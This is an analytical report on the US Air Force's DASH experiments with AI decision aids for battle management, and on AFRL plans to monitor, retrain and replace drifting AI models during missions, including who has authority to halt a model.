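The closest public evidence on aids like Air RAID comes from the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The ABMS Cross-Functional Team led the three 2025 experiments, and the 805th Combat Training Squadron, also known as the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis, hosted them at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. AFRL's 711th Human Performance Wing, which studies how people work with military systems, was a partner throughout and collected data on performance, workload and teamwork.

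The experiments use the team's Transformational Model for Decision Advantage, which divides the whole C2 process into 52 decisions. Dividing the process this way lets a developer build a small program, or "microservice", for one decision, and lets the Air Force test and replace it separately. Each 2025 experiment covered one function:

- **Perceive actionable entity:** determine what actions are possible, permissible and desirable. If a new enemy radar appears, the options might be to watch it, jam it or destroy it.
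- **Match effectors:** rank the available means of carrying out the action, such as a particular fighter with a particular missile.
- **Generate battle courses of action:** add everything else the action needs, including tankers, escorts, routes and timing.

DASH 1, in April 2025, tested the first function. Four companies and a military team wrote software for US and Canadian battle managers. The battle managers worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools, then similar scenarios with the new software. Col. Christopher Cannon, who then led the cross-functional team, said in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) that average decision time fell by a factor of seven. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people did alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with about the same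 error rate.

The seven-fold figure is useful because it measures people and software working together. But the battle managers did the run without the software first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Having half of them start with the software would have separated the two effects.

### Faster answers and subtle mistakes in DASH 2

DASH 2, in July 2025, tested software for matching weapons to targets. Battle managers tried tools from six companies and one military team in 45-minute simulations. The scenarios included Army missile defences, Navy destroyers, and space and cyber capabilities, which many of the battle managers did not normally use. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), one airman said that the process took about ten minutes without AI.

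Officials gave very different figures for the gain in speed. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many solutions. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on the cross-functional team, said that people wrote three courses of action in about 16 minutes while software wrote ten in roughly eight seconds. That is 120 times faster for the whole set, or 400 times faster per plan, as Breaking Defense calculated. The figures probably describe different parts of the task. None includes a stated allowance for the time people need to check results.

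Checking the software's solutions could take a long time. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. The department described the software's accuracy as on par with human performance, but if the software produces 30 times as many answers as people do at equal accuracy, it also produces about 30 times as many wrong ones. About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid. Ohlund estimated that a single fix would have raised this above 90 percent.

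The mistakes were also hard to spot. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. Such a plan looks sensible to anyone who doesn't know both the forecast and the weapon's limits. Claude blamed the two-week development time, which left no room for checks and balances, and said a system for real use would need longer.

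In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Maj. Gen. Luke Cropsey, the head of C3BM, suggested limiting AI at first to narrow tasks, so that people can still judge roughly what the answer should be. They can do this for a single match between weapon and target, but judging a complete course of action, the subject of the next experiment, is harder.

### DASH 3 and the human baseline

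DASH 3 took place in September 2025 with operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, and again included six companies and one military team. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy ship. People typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and only 48 percent of their options were viable and tactically valid. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that the best software reached 97 percent.

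Ohlund said there that the software was up to 90 percent faster and could produce a course of action in under a minute. A 90 percent cut from 19 minutes would leave almost two minutes, so these two figures may also measure different things. The validity comparison is uneven too, because it compares the best program with the people's overall result. The Air Force did not give scores for the other programs or say how many plans it judged.

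In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund explained that the organizers had deliberately taken the operators outside their usual training. The human score of 48 percent therefore doesn't mean that Air Force crews get half their normal plans wrong. Most of the operators knew air operations, but they had an hour to solve problems that also involved other domains. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organizers also put the operators under stress and replaced their familiar classified data with unclassified approximations.

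The operators and the software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets of missiles and jammers with their chances of success. The operators often forgot or misremembered details under pressure. The company behind the 97 percent result had reformatted all the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its program beforehand. In a war, someone would have to repeat that work whenever the data changed, and the one-minute figure presumably excludes the time it takes.

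Ohlund reported that his team saw no hallucinations in DASH 3. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier reports of errors, because a hallucination usually means that a model has made something up, whereas the plans Claude described left out a relevant fact. The best program in DASH 3 still got 3 percent of its plans wrong. One participant, 1st Lt. Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

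DASH 3 was also a weak test of whether developers had fixed the known weather problem. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff manually announced effects such as a closed airfield or a delay. A program can respond correctly to a closed airfield and still choose an infrared weapon on a cloudy day.

Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is only one of the 13 steps the model requires for an executable plan.

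### The 2026 experiments and the directorate's part in them

In May 2026 the cross-functional team ran a larger experiment, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH), which joined the three functions. Six companies and a military team again supplied the software, and Space Force personnel took part as operators for the first time. Each simulation combined three microservices from different teams, so that one microservice's output became the next one's input (DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026)). AFRL developed an "orchestrator" that passed the data between them.

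Chaining programs makes the accuracy of each one more important. If three programs in a chain are each right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent and uncorrected, the chain will be right only about 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A wrong choice in the first step may also be hard to see in the finished plan.

The available results from MASH are mostly impressions. Capt. Adam Sochia, a battle manager, told Henley that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and that with the software it could complete five or six. By then the team had also had another week of practice. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early trends showed a significant gain in speed, but that the analysis was still under way.

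Another DASH in July 2026 used software that recommended actions against targets and generated courses of action. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* that this time AFRL led the experiment jointly with the cross-functional team. A member of the Space Force led the crew, and the rules of engagement changed during the scenario. Henley gives no figures for speed or validity.

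The clearest evidence of a contribution from Rome comes from Hilliard, who now leads C2 research at the Information and Spectrum Warfare Directorate. AFRL formed that directorate in 2026 by merging the Information Directorate with its Sensors and Directed Energy directorates, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRL Restructures amid Pentagon’s Innovation Reform Effort*. Hilliard told Henley that the directorate had developed the software that assessed each run in real time, with and without the companies' tools. Operators and developers could so see at once whether a tool had helped.

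The directorate's part in the other experiments is less clear. After DASH 1, the Air Force named it as a partner for the next two events, but the official reports on those events mention only one AFRL unit, the 711th Human Performance Wing. Officials credit AFRL as a whole for the orchestrator. The decision aids came from the companies and the military software team at Nellis, so their scores don't measure how well Air RAID or any other tool from Rome performed.

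## Monitoring and replacing AI models during a mission

The DASH experiments tested software for a few days on scenarios the organizers had written. In a long campaign, an AI model may encounter weather, equipment or enemy tactics that neither its developers nor its testers foresaw. Its answers then get worse, often with no error message. The Information Directorate wants battle managers to notice the decline and repair or replace the model during the mission, a process it calls "battle management of AI".

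### How a model goes out of date

Drift is a loss of performance caused by differences between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. For example, if a model that finds vehicles in drone video is trained on labelled images that nearly all show dry ground, it may rely on dark outlines that disappear in snow.

Statisticians describe the data with two quantities:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

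Here x is an image and y is its correct label. P(x) is how often each kind of image appears, and P(y | x) is the probability that a label is correct for a given image. Snow changes P(x). If the enemy starts moving missiles in ordinary civilian trucks, P(y | x) changes, because the images look the same but some of them now have a different correct label. Software that compares new images with the training images can detect the snow but not the new use of the trucks.

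The 2020 survey *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems* advises developers to consider whether drift is sudden or gradual when they plan retraining. A storm can ruin a detector's results within minutes, while a slowly clouding lens is harder to notice because each day's images look much like the previous day's.

### From joint trials to a call for research

The idea probably grew out of trials with Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. In November 2022 a joint task force of 30 specialists took a shared set of AI tools to Project Convergence, the US Army's experiment in California, where they trained and retrained models on computers in the field. AFRL reported that in December some of them retrained models at a ground station on Salisbury Plain in England and updated a swarm of British drones in flight. Two of the AFRL staff in California,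 Nicholas Del Rio and Patrick Fisher, later became the contacts for the first two technical areas of the 2023 call.

On 17 August 2023 the directorate asked industry how a network of personnel could assess, adapt and redeploy models during a mission, including models within ABMS. Intelligence Community News' *AFRL posts Battle Management for AI RFI* reported that this "AI Task Force" would work from both forward and rear locations. The directorate also asked for examples of drift in Air Force systems that would justify the idea, which suggests it was still making the case. It opened its full call before the responses were due on 8 September. On 29 February 2024 it amended the call to rewrite Technical Area 1, the part on controlling AI systems.

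### The proposed cycle

DefenseScoop's *Air Force provides more details about plans for ‘battle management’ of AI* quotes the amendment. In the simplest case, operators already have a model that suits the new conditions, and they load it. In the hardest case, a dispersed team has to retrain, test and deploy a new model in time for the mission. The directorate calls the plan for this an "AI COA", or course of action for the software.

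In the amendment's example, a model searches a reconnaissance drone's video for objects until a change in the weather makes the results unreliable. An AI Interface Officer, a new kind of battle manager in a forward tent, monitors the drones' models for drift. An AI Safety Officer then judges how much continuing to use the model would endanger the mission. If the risk is too high, the Safety Officer works with remote specialists to find the cause and propose a remedy, such as replacing the model or fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a small set of new images. They also propose when and how to deliver the updated model, such as by uploading it to the drone at 1500 hours.

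Different faults can produce the same symptom, so the team has to find the cause before choosing a remedy. Ice on the lens also reduces the number of objects a model finds, and the best response may be to bring the drone home.

The directorate would apply the same process to the software that flies combat drones. If the enemy shot down too many of the drones, an alert would prompt operators to consider an update that is better at evasion.

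### The three parts of the system

*Artificial Intelligence and Next Generation Distributed Command and Control* lists the three pieces of software required for Technical Area 1: AI COA Design, AI Model Production and an AI Common Operating Picture.

AI COA Design would draw on a government inventory of data, algorithms, models and aircraft to rank the remedies and show operators how each would affect the whole process. For instance, a more accurate model may take longer to train and test, so operators would see the trade-off between accuracy and readiness before choosing a remedy themselves.

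AI Model Production covers manufacture, testing and delivery. Once someone approved a new model, the system would send it to the aircraft, perhaps in flight. Each aircraft would have an interface that let operators read, update or delete its models. This interface would need strong protection, since an intruder with access could also read, update or delete the models.

The AI Common Operating Picture would show where each aircraft is, which models it carries and how well those models are working. Developers could plug in different drift detectors, and operators could add reports of poor performance.

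In its 2023 request, the directorate assumed that existing networks were good enough and did not ask for new communications equipment. This conflicts with its CANVAS project, where it assumes they are not good enough.

### The toolbox of interchangeable models

An AI model can be replaced quickly only if a suitable substitute already exists. The call's second technical area, the "Federated, Composable Autonomy & AI Toolbox", would help supply one. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, organizations would share models, data and workflows under common standards without all having to use the same software platform. By December 2025 the planned standards covered data, algorithms, models, evaluation and deployment.

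If one model labels an object "truck" and its replacement labels the same object "wheeled vehicle", targeting software that searches for "truck" would ignore the object after the switch. A common standard for labels prevents this. A common standard for evaluation is just as useful, because two models' accuracy scores are comparable only if they come from the same test.

The toolbox has a history at Rome, where the directorate called for an open framework covering machine learning from design to deployment in AFRL's *StreamlinedML* (2017). The resulting platform featured in an October 2021 demonstration with Britain, which Ripple describes in *US, UK research labs collaborate on autonomy, artificial intelligence*. It brought together 15 algorithms, 12 datasets and five automated workflows for training and retraining. The British side contributed "model cards", short descriptions that help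 a commander choose between models. A card is useful in conditions such as snow only if someone has tested the model in them.

In April 2024 the directorate added that it might give contractors in Technical Area 1 government software from the toolbox, so that they would not have to build every component themselves.

### Trials and awards since 2023

The trials continued under AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States. In April 2023 the partners exchanged models between the three nations' drones. They also achieved "live retraining at the edge of models in flight", according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023). That phrase doesn't specify whether the training ran on the aircraft or, as in December 2022, on a computer on the ground, which matters if the enemy jams the link between them.

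AFRL also took part in a 2024 trial at Project Convergence, in which a joint team retrained models and deployed them onto drones, according to the British government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials*. Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon's principal director for trusted AI and autonomy, said that the partners could collect data, train, test and adapt in under ten hours (quoted in Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUKUS Tests Autonomous, AI-enabled Sensing Systems*). A uniformed "AI officer" provided oversight before a simulated strike, which is a different job from judging whether a model still works.

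These trials show that teams can retrain a model in the field and load it onto a drone. The public accounts do not give the model's accuracy before and after retraining, so they don't show how much retraining improved it.

AFRL does not appear to have announced an award under Technical Area 1, though it may have made one without publicity. It planned to test contractors' work in live exercises but has not published any results. Related work continues elsewhere in the laboratory. In January 2026 SRC announced a $24 million AFRL contract that includes work on ways to train models on less data and retrain them quickly, according to ASDNews' *SRC Awarded $24M AF Contract* (2026). In June AFWERX, AFRL's innovation arm, gave ResilienX a small-business award for monitoring the health of models on drones, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Contract awarded for model health monitoring explainable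 defense AI* (2026).

### Choosing a remedy against the clock

This invented example shows the kind of choice the ranking tool would present. A drone has four hours left in its mission, and 25 enemy vehicles pass below it each hour. Its detector normally finds 90 percent of them, but only 55 percent in snow. The old model keeps running until a new one is ready, and the preparation times include testing, approval and upload.

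| Option (invented figures) | Time until ready | Share of vehicles found once ready | Vehicles found in four hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the current model | None | 55% | 55 |
| Swap in an existing winter model | 30 minutes | 70% | 68 |
| Fine-tune the current model | 2.5 hours | 80% | 64 |
| Retrain fully | 10 hours | 88% | 55 |

The last column comes from

N = r × [a₀t + a₁(T − t)]

where r is the number of vehicles per hour, a₀ and a₁ are the old and new detection rates, t is the preparation time and T is the time left. The formula applies when t is no longer than T. Full retraining finishes six hours too late, so it adds nothing to this mission.

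The quick swap is better than fine-tuning here, but fine-tuning would be better if the mission had more than five and a half hours left. Fine-tuning would also be better if the drone's main task were to find one missile launcher in the final hour, because only the detection rate at that time would matter. The team could also do both, loading the winter model first and the fine-tuned one when it is ready, which would find about 72 vehicles.

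The speed of the communications link can change which replacement model ranks best. A 200-megabyte model takes about 27 minutes to send at one megabit per second. If jamming cuts the link to a tenth of that speed, the upload takes almost four and a half hours, and the mission ends before the model arrives.

### Noticing the failure

Measuring a model's accuracy requires correct answers to compare against, and few are available during a live mission. An analyst can check the objects that a vehicle detector has flagged. If 40 out of 50 are vehicles, about 80 percent of the detector's flags are correct, give or take 11 points. This check doesn't measure how many vehicles the detector missed. To find those, a person has to watch video in which the detector flagged nothing, which is work the detector was meant to save.

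A second sensor can help confirm what the first detects. In the 2024 trial, one drone located opposing forces and another took detailed images to confirm them. The second drone checks only what the first found, unless it searches independently.

Most drift detectors avoid the problem by flagging images that differ from the training data. According to the 2020 survey, developers can then use those images for retraining. But models can handle some unusual images well, so these detectors raise false alarms. If software checks each of ten drones once a minute and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of checks, the AI Interface Officer will get an average of six false alarms an hour and may start to ignore the alarms.

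Loss rates are also a poor way to detect that a model is failing. If each drone normally has a 10 percent chance of being shot down on a mission, a group of ten will lose two or more about 26 percent of the time by chance, so the enemy will have destroyed many aircraft before the pattern is clear.

The directorate acknowledged in 2024 that drift detection research was "still in its infancy", so it asked for a framework that could accept existing detectors, even rudimentary ones, instead of paying for new ones. This is sensible engineering because better detectors can be plugged in later. But until then, the rest of the cycle will start late or unnecessarily whenever the detector is wrong.

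*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examined a White House memorandum that requires agencies to monitor AI after buying it but gives no baseline for recognizing a shift in the data and no threshold for retraining. The study rated the guidance on monitoring and updates as more usable for targeting systems, but found that programme staff had to assemble it from scattered documents.

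### Testing a rushed replacement

A new model needs to be tested in the conditions where the old one failed, but labelled images of those conditions are scarce. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model errs on fewer than 1 percent of images, a tester must run it on about 300 independent images without an error. The team would also want those images for training, but testing a model on its own training images overstates its accuracy.

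*Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (2023) warns that retraining can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old knowledge as it learns something new. A detector adapted to snow might fail when the drone flies back over dry ground, so the team has to repeat the old tests too. The paper proposes combining monitoring and adaptation with certification and continued recertification. Its experiments support the monitoring and retraining parts.

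The enemy may also have influenced the new data. Slides by Sablon (2025) list manipulation of training data among the threats that military AI must resist. An enemy who knows that a team retrains on new video could park decoys under the drone's route and teach the next model to ignore real launchers.

The Department of the Air Force (2026) favours speed in the AI strategy it released in April. It wants testers to produce "sufficient evidence for a rapid fielding decision, not an exhaustive checklist". It also wants testing to be continuous and proportionate to the mission's risk, which suits models that drift. But the strategy doesn't define sufficient evidence, and it shifts the role of the department's Data and AI Board from managing risk to "aggressive barrier removal". A team with two hours to replace a targeting model would get little help from the strategy in deciding which tests to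 skip.

### Who can stop a model

In the drone example, the AI Safety Officer evaluates the risk and coordinates the remedy. The example doesn't explicitly give that officer or anyone else the power to switch the model off. This omission matters most when no replacement is ready and someone must decide whether to keep using a bad model or go without one.

The 2026 strategy gives decision authority to "Mission Owners", the leaders who bring AI into their own areas of work. It makes delivering capability quickly their primary responsibility, which gives them a reason to keep a doubtful model running. The strategy calls for "robust fallback mechanisms" and promises later guidance on who decides what, but does not specify who may halt a model.

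One workable rule would let the AI Safety Officer suspend a model immediately but require the mission commander's approval to resume its use. During a suspension, analysts would have to watch the video themselves, and a drone that depends on the model to avoid missiles might be safer with a poor model than with none. Commanders would need to decide how to handle such cases before takeoff, especially for aircraft that may lose contact with the officer.
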